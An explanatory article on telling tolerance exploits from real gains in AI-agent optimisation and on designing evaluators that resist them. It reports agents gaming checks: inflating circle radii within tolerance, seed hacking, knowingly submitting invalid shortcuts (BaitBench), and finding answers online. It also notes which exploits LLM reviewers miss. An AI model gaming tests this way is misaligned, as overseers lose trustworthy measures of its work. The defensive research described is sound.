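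Seed hacking means retrying a run with different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, until a lucky run passes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents, Codex and Claude Code, made about 10,000 runs on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Results had to pass a statistical test. In its log, Claude dismissed rerunning one promising setting with a new seed as a lottery, and later noted that the test had blocked that setting. The agents still made real progress, and Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. In the last round, the agents planned more steps than they needed and counted only those taken until the loss crossed the target. One model crossed it at step 2,920 of a planned 3,050.

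A significance test limits the chance that a single submission passes by luck, but not the chance that at least one of many attempts does. If a contestant tests a program with a true mean of exactly 3.28 in 100 separate batches and submits only the best, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one batch passes at the 1 per cent level. METR points out that the speedrun's history shows only the ideas that worked, and that nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts came before the four records co-credited to AI agents.

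Parameter Golf, a related contest run by OpenAI, also sets a minimum improvement. A new entry must beat the leader by at least 0.005 nats (the speedrun's unit of loss) and show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is real, according to the contest's *Record submissions* page. The 0.005-nat margin is five times the amount by which the speedrun's untested records missed their target.

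## Telling a tolerance exploit from a real improvement

A tolerance exploit and a real improvement can produce the same score. The most reliable way to tell them apart is to repair the solution, changing it slightly until it satisfies every constraint exactly, and then score it again. Several signs suggest that a result needs this test, but each can also have an innocent cause. Whether it is cheating to use a tolerance that everyone can read in the evaluator's code is a separate question that depends mostly on what the entrant claims.

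### Signs of an exploit

The size of a gain is the easiest sign to check. An optimiser that uses the whole tolerance gains τ times the sum of the shadow prices, or a little less if it leaves part of the solution fixed. FrugalEvo's gain of 12.997 millionths on 26 circles almost matches the 13 millionths that uniformly inflating the radii would add. If real gains were spread evenly between zero and the ceiling of 15.6 millionths, only about one in 2,600 would land that close to 13.

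A real improvement could still match the prediction by chance, especially if someone compares many records with several predicted values. A gain well below the ceiling doesn't show that the improvement is real, because an optimiser may use only part of the tolerance. Gains above the ceiling are more informative, since the tolerance cannot explain all of the increase.

Agreement between systems is only weak evidence of a real improvement. Chen and colleagues list a score of 2.635996 for SwarmResearch, a system that coordinates several coding agents. This score matches FrugalEvo's best to six decimal places. Two searches that reach the same value have probably found the same optimum, but it may be the optimum of the problem as loosened by the evaluator's tolerance. Two programs that inflate the same packing by the same amount will also get the same score.

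One of FrugalEvo's other tasks has no constraints, so there is no tolerance to exploit. The task is to place 14 points anywhere in space so that the shortest distance between them is as large as possible relative to the longest. The best runs of all five systems, with both sets of models, reached the same score of 4.165783, so FrugalEvo had no lead. This fits the idea that its lead in circle packing came from the tolerance, although this task may simply have been easier.

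The residuals, the amounts by which a solution violates or clears each constraint, give more detail than the score. Solver error scatters the residuals of touching circles around zero in a genuine packing, whereas they cluster at the tolerance limit in one that exploits the tolerance. The cluster is easy to see in a packing of 26 circles with every circle locked in place, because it has about 78 contacts, as many as the coordinates and radii that define it.

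Residuals near the limit can also come from a solver that stops as soon as all violations drop below a millionth. These residuals usually vary in size, whereas deliberate inflation makes them nearly equal. But nearly equal residuals don't prove intent, because a programmer who copies the evaluator's loosened constraints into the solver will get them without planning to.

Code that exploits a tolerance on purpose often contains a constant that matches it. For example, the geometry of circles gives no reason to add $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to every radius. But $10^{-6}$ is a common default in numerical code, so finding it does not prove an exploit, and the reader has to check how the program uses it. Subtracting a small constant from each radius provides a safety margin and lowers the score. Adding one after the solver has finished raises the score only by using room that the solver left or that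 the tolerance allows.

Another sign of a tolerance exploit is a late gain that leaves the solution's structure unchanged. The structure of a packing is the list of which circles touch each other or a wall. Late in a search, the current layout has little room left for improvement, so a real gain often needs a different layout, while inflating the radii doesn't. But a solver that runs for longer can also make a real gain in the same layout by adding correct digits. On EinsteinArena, for example, agents worked on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping each other. They reduced the overlaps to zero while keeping the same 17,088 active pairs of spheres.

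Finally, a gain that vanishes on other hardware, in higher precision or on fresh inputs may be a tolerance exploit. Gains from rounding depend on how a particular machine rounds, and a faulty GPU program may pass only with certain inputs. But innocent causes are also common: a program tuned for one GPU can be slower on another, and the best of many noisy results usually looks worse when someone repeats the test.

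The size of the drop from public to hidden test scores helps to separate exploits from real improvements. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with a public test set and a hidden one. About 70 per cent of the runs without reward hacking scored at least slightly worse on the hidden data. On the task scored by accuracy, their median drop was half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for the runs with reward hacking. The judges who classified the runs had seen the hidden scores, so these figures do not independently validate the classification.

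### A four-step test

The signs can only raise suspicion. The following steps measure how much of a score depends on the tolerance.

1. Recompute the score from the saved solution with separately written code, and record every residual.
2. Check every constraint with τ = 0.
3. Repair the solution and score it again.
4. Repeat the optimisation with several tolerances and extrapolate the scores to τ = 0.

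The recomputation guards against mistakes in the original evaluator, so it should start from the circles and ignore any total the candidate program reports.

A strict check in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can reject circles that merely touch. Exact fractions avoid this problem. Every floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The squared overlap condition requires the squared distance between two centres to be at least the square of the sum of their radii. The squared distance is the squared difference in $x$ plus the squared difference in $y$, so the whole condition needs only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and a computer can evaluate it without any rounding. A failure at this stage means little, because a violation of $10^{-17}$ fails just as a violation of $10^{-6}$ does. The strict check is most useful for certifying the repaired solution.

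The same steps apply to GPU code and speed benchmarks. The independent check uses a 64-bit reference and new inputs, and the repair restores whatever work the program skipped, as Poudel and colleagues did for the missing step in two cache policies.

### Repairing the circle packings

The simplest way to repair a packing is to subtract the same amount from every radius. Subtracting half a millionth removes overlaps of up to a millionth between two circles and up to half a millionth between a circle and a wall. If FrugalEvo's best packing has no larger violations, this repair reduces the sum of its 26 radii by 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013, from 2.635996082 to 2.635983082. The repaired packing is then no longer a record, because its sum is three billionths below the best-known value.

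If some circles stick out by a full millionth, the repair must also shrink the whole layout by a factor of 1.000001, which lowers the sum to 2.635980446. This is the worst case for a tolerance of a millionth, so repairing FrugalEvo's packing gives a strictly feasible one with at least that sum.

Lange and colleagues needed a much smaller correction for ShinkaEvolve, $10^{-8}$ per radius. Their paper gives the original score as 2.635983099, which the correction lowers to 2.635982839, while *ThetaEvolve*'s appendix gives the original score as 2.635983283. The 2.63598283 in *ThetaEvolve*'s main table is probably not a misprint, because it matches the corrected score with the last digit cut off.

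The table shows what these reductions do to each score. The last column gives the difference from the best-known value of 2.635983085, in millionths.

| Packing | Reported sum | Subtracted from each radius | Sum after repair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrugalEvo, GPT models | 2.635996082 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.635983082 | −0.003 |
| FrugalEvo, GLM models | 2.635990087 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 2.635977087 | −6.0 |
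| ShinkaEvolve, score in *ThetaEvolve* | 2.635983283 | $10^{-8}$ | 2.635983023 | −0.06 |
| ShinkaEvolve, score in its own paper | 2.635983099 | $10^{-8}$ | 2.635982839 | −0.25 |

None of the repaired packings beats the best-known value. But subtracting the same amount from every radius shrinks all the circles to fix the worst overlap, so a repaired score is only a lower limit on what a layout can achieve. This repair may have shrunk the GLM packing too much. If its program had inflated each radius by only 0.27 millionths, the packing before inflation would equal the best-known one. A better repair keeps the centres and computes the largest radii that fit with zero tolerance. It is worth trying when a result narrowly misses a record after the cruder repair.

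Some solutions can't be repaired without becoming much worse. In the pipeline example, the repair is either to close the pipeline fully, which leaves the customers with nothing, or to open it and pay 1,000 instead of 0.01. Either repair shows that the original solution was worthless, even though it violated the constraint by only a hundred-thousandth.

### Extrapolating to zero tolerance

Repair tests a single solution, whereas repeating the optimisation shows how the best achievable score changes with the tolerance. For circle packing, the best score is a straight line in τ. If the best-known packing of 26 circles is optimal, the highest possible score is 2.635998721 with a tolerance of one millionth and 2.636014357 with two millionths. Following the line back to zero gives

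$$2 \times 2.635998721 - 2.636014357 = 2.635983085,$$

which is the strict value. A better layout would produce a line that reaches zero tolerance at a higher score.

This works only if each optimisation starts from the same layout and runs until it has used the whole tolerance, because scores from complete searches vary too much. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the scores from three runs of OpenEvolve with the same models and budget had a standard deviation of 0.0015, about a hundred times what a tolerance of a millionth can add.

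It also takes at least three tolerances to reveal whether the gain changes nonlinearly with the tolerance. When a constraint has the form $x^2 \le \tau$, for example, the gain grows with the square root of the tolerance, so a straight line through two points gives the wrong strict value.

### Two small records on EinsteinArena

Two of the records that Bianchi and colleagues report for EinsteinArena are improvements small enough to need this test. For 21 circles in a rectangle, the sum of the radii rose by 0.000000122 to 2.365832255. In the Tammes problem, which asks for 50 points on a sphere with the closest two as far apart as possible, the smallest distance rose from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721.

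The rectangle's width and height may add up to at most 2. Suppose the evaluator lets each pair of circles overlap by τ and lets the width and height add up to 2 + τ. Subtracting τ/2 from every radius removes the overlaps and makes the width and the height each smaller by τ, so they now add up to at most 2 − τ. The best strict packing for that limit has a sum of $S(1 - \tau/2)$. Restoring the τ/2 to all 21 circles gives an upper limit of

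$$S + \tau\left(\frac{21}{2} - \frac{S}{2}\right) \approx S + 9.3\tau.$$

This is lower than the earlier estimate of 12.9τ, which assumed a separate tolerance at each wall. The evaluator's tolerance would have to be at least $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ to account for the whole improvement. With a tolerance of $10^{-9}$, more than 90 per cent of the improvement would have to be real. With OpenEvolve's tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the tolerance could account for a gain 76 times as large.

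The Tammes problem is harder to exploit. Its only constraint is that the points lie on a sphere of radius 1. If the evaluator accepts points up to τ away from the surface, moving them all outwards by τ increases every distance by the same proportion, which adds about 0.51τ to the score. A gain of 0.0000002 would then require a tolerance of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, about 30 times the tolerance needed for the circles. If the evaluator moves each point onto the sphere before it measures the distances, there is nothing to exploit. Bianchi and colleagues describe this step for another problem about points on a sphere, but not for this one.

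The definitions of the circle-packing and Tammes problems don't mention tolerances, so readers have to look for them in the evaluators' code. The code and the best solutions are public, so anyone can repair the circles by reducing their radii and the Tammes points by moving them onto the sphere. A fair comparison must also repair the previous record, since it may violate the constraints too.

A third small record on the platform needs no such check. For 16 points in a plane, the squared ratio of the largest distance to the smallest fell from 12.889266 to 12.889230. As with FrugalEvo's 14 points, the problem has no constraints to loosen, and the improvement is far larger than any rounding error.

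### Detecting exploits in code and transcripts

A language model can also look for reward hacking by reading an agent's program or the transcript of its work. The evidence on this method, mostly from coding tasks, is fairly encouraging.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, compared such judges with held-out tests, which the agent never sees. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests, so it could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into its program. A judge model then read the problem and the final program, but not the tests.

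The comparison of judges covered 308 submissions from the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were confirmed hacks. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each missed two of the hacks. GPT-5 raised three false alarms and GPT-4.1 raised two. All the misses were on problems where the tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected valid answers. The true number of misses may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only submissions that some automatic method had flagged and assumed that nearly all the others were honest.

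Held-out tests were worse at identifying reward hacks. Fourteen programs, including some from Google's Gemini, passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Only seven of these were reward hacks, while three used shortcuts that work for some inputs and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcut programs also passed the held-out tests.

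Two of GPT-5's false alarms are especially relevant to tolerances. In both, the program calculated the correct answer and then adjusted it to the number of decimal places the checker expected. Each solution was sound, but a constant that matched the evaluator misled the judge.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, looks for cheating in complete transcripts of agents' work. Its staff began with deliberately oversensitive reviewer models, then checked the flagged cases by hand and refined the models' instructions, paying particular attention to cases where the models disagreed. In the finished system, several models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10 that a transcript contains a given kind of cheating, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5.

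The review found few successful cheats. CAISI reports them in at least 0.3 per cent of transcripts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and at least 0.1 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. In the four Cybench cases, the agent found the solution online; three involved GPT-5 and one o3. Looking up an answer leaves obvious traces, such as a web search, but a tolerance exploit may not.

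The results apply only partly to tolerances. A judge can spot a line that adds half a millionth to every radius about as easily as it can spot a hard-coded answer. But it will find little in the code when the extra score comes from an ordinary solver call with loose settings, because the evidence is in the output. Held-out tests are useful for GPU code, which must work on many inputs. A packing problem has only one instance, so the nearest equivalent is a check with zero tolerance.

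CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when they received the intended solution to each task. Nobody knows the best solution to an open mathematical problem, but a reviewer could instead receive the tolerance, the largest gain it allows and the list of residuals. Calculating these is most of what it takes to tell an exploit from a real improvement, so the model is mainly useful for explaining how the program produced the violations.

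Judges may also do less well on larger projects. Gabor and colleagues put GPT-5's false-alarm rate at 1 per cent on their contest problems, compared with 4.6 per cent in METR's study of more complex tasks. The judge missed about one hack in six in both.

### Is using a published tolerance cheating?

One view is that public rules define a contest and apply equally to all entrants. If the evaluator's code allows circles to overlap by a millionth, a program that uses this allowance has followed the rules, and its rivals could have done the same. On EinsteinArena, agents can download each evaluator and run it as often as they like before they submit. It would be odd to publish the code and then expect entrants to follow an unwritten rule.

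The opposing view is that an arrangement with overlaps is not a packing, because the mathematical problem existed before the evaluator and no program can change its definition. Chen and colleagues describe the task as finding the largest sum of radii "subject to non-overlap and containment constraints", with no mention of a tolerance.

*EvilGenie* contains the reverse conflict, where the evaluator is stricter than the problem statement. One problem asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent that hard-codes this pair answers the written problem correctly but also fits its program to the test. Gabor and colleagues leave open whether the text or the tests should take priority.

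NIST offers a useful standard for deciding whether a measurement is valid. A solution that violates the evaluator's intent makes the measurement invalid, even if it breaks no written rule and regardless of what the model understood. A tolerance meant to allow for rounding and solver error no longer serves that purpose when a program uses it to raise its score. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intent. This weakens the argument that the rules treat everyone equally, because the ranking partly reflects who was willing to use the tolerance.

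Separating the score from the claim resolves much of the disagreement. FrugalEvo's 2.635996082 is the correct score under a rule that allows small violations, and comparing it with other scores under the same rule is fair. However, readers will take the claim of a new state of the art in circle packing to mean that the circles fit. On the available numbers, that claim fails, and the packing roughly ties with the best-known one. Chen and colleagues disclose the radius increases and note that human experts have not validated the solutions. A headline that gave the tolerance next to the score would have avoided the problem.

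Whether the agent knew it was exploiting the tolerance doesn't change whether the circles overlap, but it does affect how far people can trust the agent with other work. *BaitBench*, published in August 2026, has some of the best evidence on whether agents know they are taking shortcuts, although its shortcuts are in the data rather than in numerical tolerances.

Prasad and colleagues built three kinds of prediction task. In one, the samples come in groups, such as several measurements from the same user, and each group has its own offset:

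$$y = \text{learnable signal} + \text{group offset} + \text{noise}.$$

The same groups appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate each group's offset by averaging its training results. The hidden test has new groups, so these averages don't help there. In another task, the training data contain near-copies of the public test samples with the same answers. In the last task, the labels are random, with even odds, so no legitimate method can reliably beat 50 per cent.

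Seven agents attempted 180 tasks each, and judge models classed 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In half the runs, the prompt included a warning against such shortcuts. The warning lowered the average rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4.

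These rates do not measure dishonesty, because the judges were instructed to also count ordinary optimisation that ended in a misleading score. Estimating group offsets is a standard statistical method when future data will come from the same groups, and the prompt without the warning asked for the lowest error without saying that the groups would change. An agent given that prompt resembles one that reads a tolerance in the evaluator's code and takes it as part of the problem. Estimating the offsets is harder to excuse in the runs with the warning.

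Another judge model checked for signs that the agents recognised the shortcut, using only runs that both main judges had classed as reward hacking. It found them in 88 to 100 per cent of these runs for six of the seven agents. Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. Their detailed figures support the weaker claim that most agents knew which shortcut they were using, but far fewer said that it might be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7 per cent of its reward-hacking runs and presented it as a successful strategy in 43.2 per cent. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 1.1 and 77.9 per cent.

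FrugalEvo's models may well have seen the tolerance in the evaluator's code. Only the transcripts of the run could show whether the models treated the larger radii as a legitimate improvement, a harmless adjustment or a trick, and even they might not.

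## Designing evaluators that leave little to exploit

An evaluator leaves little to exploit if violating a constraint never raises the score. For a packing problem, the evaluator can easily ensure this by repairing each solution, checking the repaired version in exact arithmetic and scoring only that version. Where no quick repair exists, a penalty for violations can remove the incentive instead, but one that is too small is worse than an ordinary tolerance. Automated reviewers catch cruder hacks, but there is little evidence that they catch tolerance exploits.

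### Exact arithmetic

Computers round most fractions but not integers. An evaluator can therefore multiply every coordinate and radius by $10^{12}$, round the results to integers and use those for the rest of the check. The squared overlap condition then compares two integers exactly, so the check needs no tolerance and the evaluator accepts only strictly feasible solutions.

Rounding moves each circle slightly, so each radius has to shrink by about $10^{-12}$ of its length to avoid overlaps. A more serious limitation is that the method covers only calculations that use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It also doesn't suit GPU code, because correct programs round differently from one another. Calibrated tolerances are the nearest equivalent there.

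EinsteinArena uses exact arithmetic for submissions made of whole numbers. This settled its best-known result, which concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres of radius 1 that can touch a central one without overlapping each other. In 11 dimensions, the difference between a valid and an invalid arrangement can be smaller than the rounding error of an ordinary floating-point number. Bianchi and colleagues had to revise the evaluator after its launch, and it now calculates overlaps to 80 digits.

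Computing with more digits reduces the error an evaluator can miss, but doesn't eliminate it. One agent reduced the overlap in an arrangement of 594 spheres from about $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-50}$, but the arrangement was still invalid. The agent then noticed that most inner products of the centres (the sums of the products of their matching coordinates) were close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave a provably valid arrangement.

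The centres must be 2 from the origin and at least 2 from each other. In the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres, one centre has a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 2, and another has four coordinates equal to 1, one of them in the same position as the 2. The squared distance between them is $(2-1)^2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$, so they are exactly the minimum distance of 2 apart.

### Interval arithmetic

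Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. It rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the true value always lies inside.

The agents' later arrangement of 604 spheres has coordinates that involve $\sqrt{2}$, which no fraction equals. For some pairs of centres the inner product is $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2}$, and the spheres don't overlap as long as it is at most 2. Two lines are enough to prove this:

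$$\sqrt{2} \in [1.4142,\ 1.4143]$$
$$1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2} \in [1.9428,\ 1.9429]$$

The upper end is below 2, so the spheres are certainly apart.

If the range had included 2, the evaluator would have needed more digits. If two objects touch exactly, more digits may never decide the case, so the evaluator has to reject undecided cases and entrants have to leave a tiny gap. Interval arithmetic is also slower than ordinary arithmetic, and the ranges can become uselessly wide in a long calculation. Mathematicians accept these drawbacks when they need a proof. Thomas Hales used interval arithmetic to check the many inequalities in his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of equal spheres.

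Interval arithmetic can also cover a whole range of inputs at once, including those between sample points. On EinsteinArena, the evaluator for one problem estimates the maximum of a polynomial around a circle by testing a million evenly spaced points. The peak could fall between two points, but a polynomial of degree 69 varies so slowly that the evaluator can underestimate the peak by only about one part in a hundred million.

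Another of the platform's evaluators is easier to exploit. A problem about prime numbers requires a function to stay at or below 1 for every $x \ge 1$, and the evaluator tests 10 million random values of $x$, up to ten times the largest number in the solution's list. A random sample can miss a violation over a narrow range. This function changes only at whole numbers, so the evaluator could test every whole number in the range instead. If the largest number in the list is below a million, that takes no more evaluations than the random sample. Values of $x$ beyond that range would still go unchecked, even with exact arithmetic.

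### Repair before scoring

An evaluator can correct a solution before scoring it. If it shrinks the circles in a packing until none overlap, a program gains nothing by inflating the radii. Every corrected packing is strictly feasible, so none can score above the strict optimum.

In several EinsteinArena problems, the evaluator adjusts the submission to satisfy a constraint. In the prime number problem, it limits the submitted values to between −10 and 10, then adjusts one of them so that a required equation holds. The same approach would have removed the slack from the older test problem g03, where the squares of ten numbers must add up to 1 but the evaluator accepts a total of 1.0001. Dividing each number by the square root of that total brings the sum of the squares back to 1, and the impossible score of −1.0005 becomes −1.

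A crude repair can mislead the search. If one pair of circles in a packing of 26 overlaps by 0.01, shrinking every radius by 0.005 lowers the sum of the radii by 0.13, and a promising layout falls far down the ranking because of a single fault. Fixing the centres and recomputing the radii by linear programming preserves more of the score, but it puts a solver with its own tolerance inside the evaluator, so an exact check should follow. Sander combined a small shrink with a zero-tolerance check in Discovery Loop, and Packomania accepted all ten of its records. Some problems, such as the one in which a solver left the pipeline unbuilt, have no easy repair.

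### Penalties that outweigh the gain

When repair isn't possible, the evaluator can charge for violations:

$$\text{score} = f(x) - \rho\, v(x),$$

where $v(x)$ is the largest violation and $\rho$ is the penalty per unit. A small violation of every constraint by $v$ can raise $f$ by about $v\sum_k \lambda_k$, so violations don't pay if

$$\rho > \sum_k \lambda_k.$$

If the evaluator instead penalises each violation separately and adds up the penalties, $\rho$ only has to exceed the largest shadow price, because the penalty for each violation then needs to outweigh only the gain from that violation.

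For circle packing, the sum of the shadow prices is $S + n/2$, or about 15.64 for 26 circles, and the formula holds for violations of any size. A program whose largest violation is $v$ can therefore score at most $S + (15.64 - \rho)v$. The table gives the most a program could gain or lose relative to $S$.

| Penalty per unit | Violation of a millionth | Violation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5.6 millionths | +0.056 |
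| 15 | +0.6 millionths | +0.006 |
| 20 | −4.4 millionths | −0.044 |

A penalty of 10 is much worse than a tolerance of a millionth, because the tolerance at least limits how far the circles can overlap. With the penalty alone, the program gains more the further they overlap.

The designer can choose a safe penalty without knowing the optimum. Circles in a unit square cover an area of at most 1, so $S$ is at most $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88. Any penalty above 15.88 is therefore enough.

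Squaring the violation, which many programmers do to keep the score smooth, defeats the purpose of the penalty. The square of a tiny number is far smaller than the number itself, so a small enough violation always gains more than the penalty subtracts. With a penalty of $10^6 v^2$, the best violation is about 8 millionths and the gain is 61 millionths, four times what a tolerance of a millionth would allow.

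Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may find solutions that score higher by ignoring a penalised constraint. It recommends raising the penalty "substantially" and, if that fails, telling the model that solutions which violate the constraint are invalid regardless of score. The guide doesn't give a formula for the penalty or report how well the advice works. If the designer can estimate the shadow prices, the inequality above gives a specific number for the penalty.

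A huge penalty is safe, but it makes the ranking depend mainly on which solver is the most precise. At a million per unit of overlap, an overlap of $10^{-8}$ from an imprecise solver incurs a penalty of 0.01, which is larger than most late improvements.

### Quality and speed in one score

A pass mark makes surplus quality worthless. In the earlier example, a model scores 80 on a test with a pass mark of 76, and each point it gives up makes it 3 per cent faster. The evaluator could instead subtract a price for every point lost:

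$$\text{score} = \text{speed gain in per cent} - c \times \text{points lost}.$$

With $c = 5$, the agent would gain 12 and lose 20 by giving up four points of quality, so it doesn't. With $c = 2$, it gains a net 1 for every point it gives up, and it would keep lowering quality until the model was useless, so it is sensible to keep a minimum quality as well.

The designer has to decide how much speed a given gain in quality is worth. If the scoring formula sets this value implicitly, it can be far too low. When Jin and colleagues evolved programs for the NanoGPT speedrun, their search ranked programs by step time multiplied by loss. An extra loss of 0.0003 on 3.28 then counted the same as a slowdown of 0.009 per cent, which would hardly discourage a program from accepting the extra loss to run faster.

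A score that trades quality against speed also includes the measurement noise in quality. On 500 questions, the result of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is equivalent to a 9 per cent change in speed if $c = 5$. An agent that keeps the best of ten independent attempts would gain about 14 per cent by luck alone. With a pass mark, luck matters only for models near the mark, where it can decide whether they pass. Both designs need fresh questions for the final test.

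Google Cloud warns in its guide that when the score is a weighted sum, AlphaEvolve may find one component that is easy to raise and neglect the others. It suggests lowering that component's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. The guide reports no measured effects.

### A forgiving score and a strict check

Strictness alone can leave a search without feedback. The best-known kind of packing for 26 circles has about 78 contacts, and a typical solver leaves each one slightly too tight or slightly too loose. If the two errors are equally likely and independent across contacts, the chance that all 78 pass a zero-tolerance check is $2^{-78}$, or about 1 in $3 \times 10^{23}$, so even an almost perfect packing would practically always fail.

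The kissing number problem shows how a more informative score can help a search. An arrangement of 594 spheres is either valid or not, but EinsteinArena adds up the amounts by which pairs of centres are too close, and agents try to reduce the total to zero. Early submissions got stuck at 0.156. A different arrangement then reached 0.0119, and later agents refined it until the total was zero. A strict check would have rejected every submission before the last, and nobody could have told which arrangement to build on.

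Only a total of zero counts as a solution, so no one can claim a record with overlapping spheres. In this two-stage arrangement, a forgiving score guides the search and a strict, independent check decides what to accept. Lange and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did much the same with circle packings, searching with a tolerance and then shrinking the radii.

Bäuerle and colleagues describe a mathematician who faced the same shortage of feedback when using AlphaEvolve. The mathematician wanted to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. The score counted only hyperplanes, so it gave the search no sign of whether it was getting closer to using one fewer. The AlphaEvolve team suggested accepting solutions that miss some edges, with a fairly high penalty for each one missed. The mathematician worried that cutting 99 per cent of the edges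 is a very different problem from cutting all of them.

Penalising each missed edge slightly more than one extra hyperplane would ensure that the best-scoring solution cuts every edge. One extra hyperplane can always cut one more edge, so a solution that misses $u$ edges can be completed with at most $u$ more hyperplanes, which worsen the score by less than the penalty for the missed edges. The search can still pass through incomplete solutions.

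Strict checks do less harm where valid solutions are easy to reach. Sander used zero tolerance throughout and still broke ten records. Shrinking the circles a little makes any packing valid, and each candidate program ran its own optimiser for two minutes, using whatever internal feedback its code provided. Shrinking isn't an option in the kissing number problem, because all the spheres must have the same size.

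The strict check should examine more than the final winner. If the search selects parents using the forgiving score and an exploit spreads through the population, every candidate left at the end may fail the strict check. Scoring repaired solutions during the search or separately saving strictly feasible ones as they appear avoids this.

The check should also be independent of the solver, as in Discovery Loop, where the two share no code. If they shared a distance function, a mistake in it would affect the packing and the check in the same way.

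### Minimum improvements

To take first place on EinsteinArena, a submission must beat the current best by at least δ, which Bianchi and colleagues choose separately for each problem. They want δ low enough to encourage step-by-step progress and high enough that trivial changes or rounding differences between machines can't change the leader.

This threshold doesn't test whether a solution is feasible. Suppose δ is one millionth and the evaluator has a tolerance of one millionth for walls and overlaps. The tolerance can add 15.6 millionths to the score of a 26-circle packing, so 15 agents could take the record one after another by enlarging the same layout slightly more each time.

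Raising the minimum improvement δ to 20 millionths would stop them, but an entrant with a real gain of 5 millionths could still use the tolerance to make up the rest and take the record with overlapping circles. The higher threshold would also reject an honest entrant with a gain of 10 millionths. A minimum improvement is useful once the solutions are strictly feasible, because it then only has to absorb rounding.

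### Reviews and audits

Google Cloud recommends that evaluators reject programs that use certain Python functions or change code outside the permitted region, run each program twice to see whether the output changes, and flag programs that finish in microseconds. The check for forbidden edits would have caught the edit to an off-limits function that led the cache policy to keep every token. None of these checks would detect a packing with slightly inflated radii, because permitted code produces it and the output is the same on every run.

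The guide also advises fixing random seeds so that the same program always gets the same score. This prevents a program from succeeding through a lucky draw, but it lets a search adapt to the inputs that the seed produces. The guide therefore recommends testing the winning programs on held-out data.

AlphaEvolve's interface has a critique agent, a language model that checks the evaluator and the rest of the setup for known weaknesses before a run. The AlphaEvolve team based the agent's instructions on hacks they had already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months and describe the agent as effective at finding common problems. But hacks still appeared often during the runs. For example, one program defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many hacks the agent prevented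 or how many got through.

The mathematicians found many of the remaining hacks by looking at the results. Some used the graph of scores to judge whether chance or rounding error could explain the improvements. They also asked for extra measures, such as the best score among solutions with no violations, which shows directly how much of a lead comes from the tolerance.

Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, a program-evolution system that keeps suspected hacks out of the pool of parents. They compared runs with and without the reviewing agent, and with and without access to a database of past attempts, using two models. For each condition, the table gives the best sum of radii for 26 circles from two runs, excluding scores above 3.

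| Model | Database | With reviewer | Without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The reviewer didn't improve the best score in any of the four comparisons, although the paper's text claims it did for the stronger model. Reviewing uses part of the budget, and the runs with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. Two runs are too few to show that the reviewer did harm, and removing fake scores is worthwhile even if it doesn't lead to better packings.

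The score of 2.63599 is also suspicious. Allowing for rounding, it exceeds the best-known value by 2 to 12 millionths, which a tolerance of a millionth could fully explain. One of the packings with this score passed the reviewer. If Vesper's evaluator has OpenEvolve's tolerance, the reviewer probably let a tolerance exploit through while removing cruder hacks.

Designers can also attack an evaluator before anyone uses it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which has a coding agent map how a benchmark works, search it for flaws and write a program that scores as high as possible without solving the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and got near-perfect scores on nine of them.

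A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. The original attacks rarely worked after that, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of repair and attack brought the share from near 100 per cent to under 10 per cent, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks had basic design faults, such as running the agent and the evaluator in the same process. BenchJack both made the attacks and measured the result, so a share of zero means only that it found no more hackable tasks.

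Most of these flaws involved tampering or leaked answers. Designers of numerical evaluators should attack them again after every repair. A simple attack is to start an optimiser from the best-known solution and see whether the score rises without any change in the layout.

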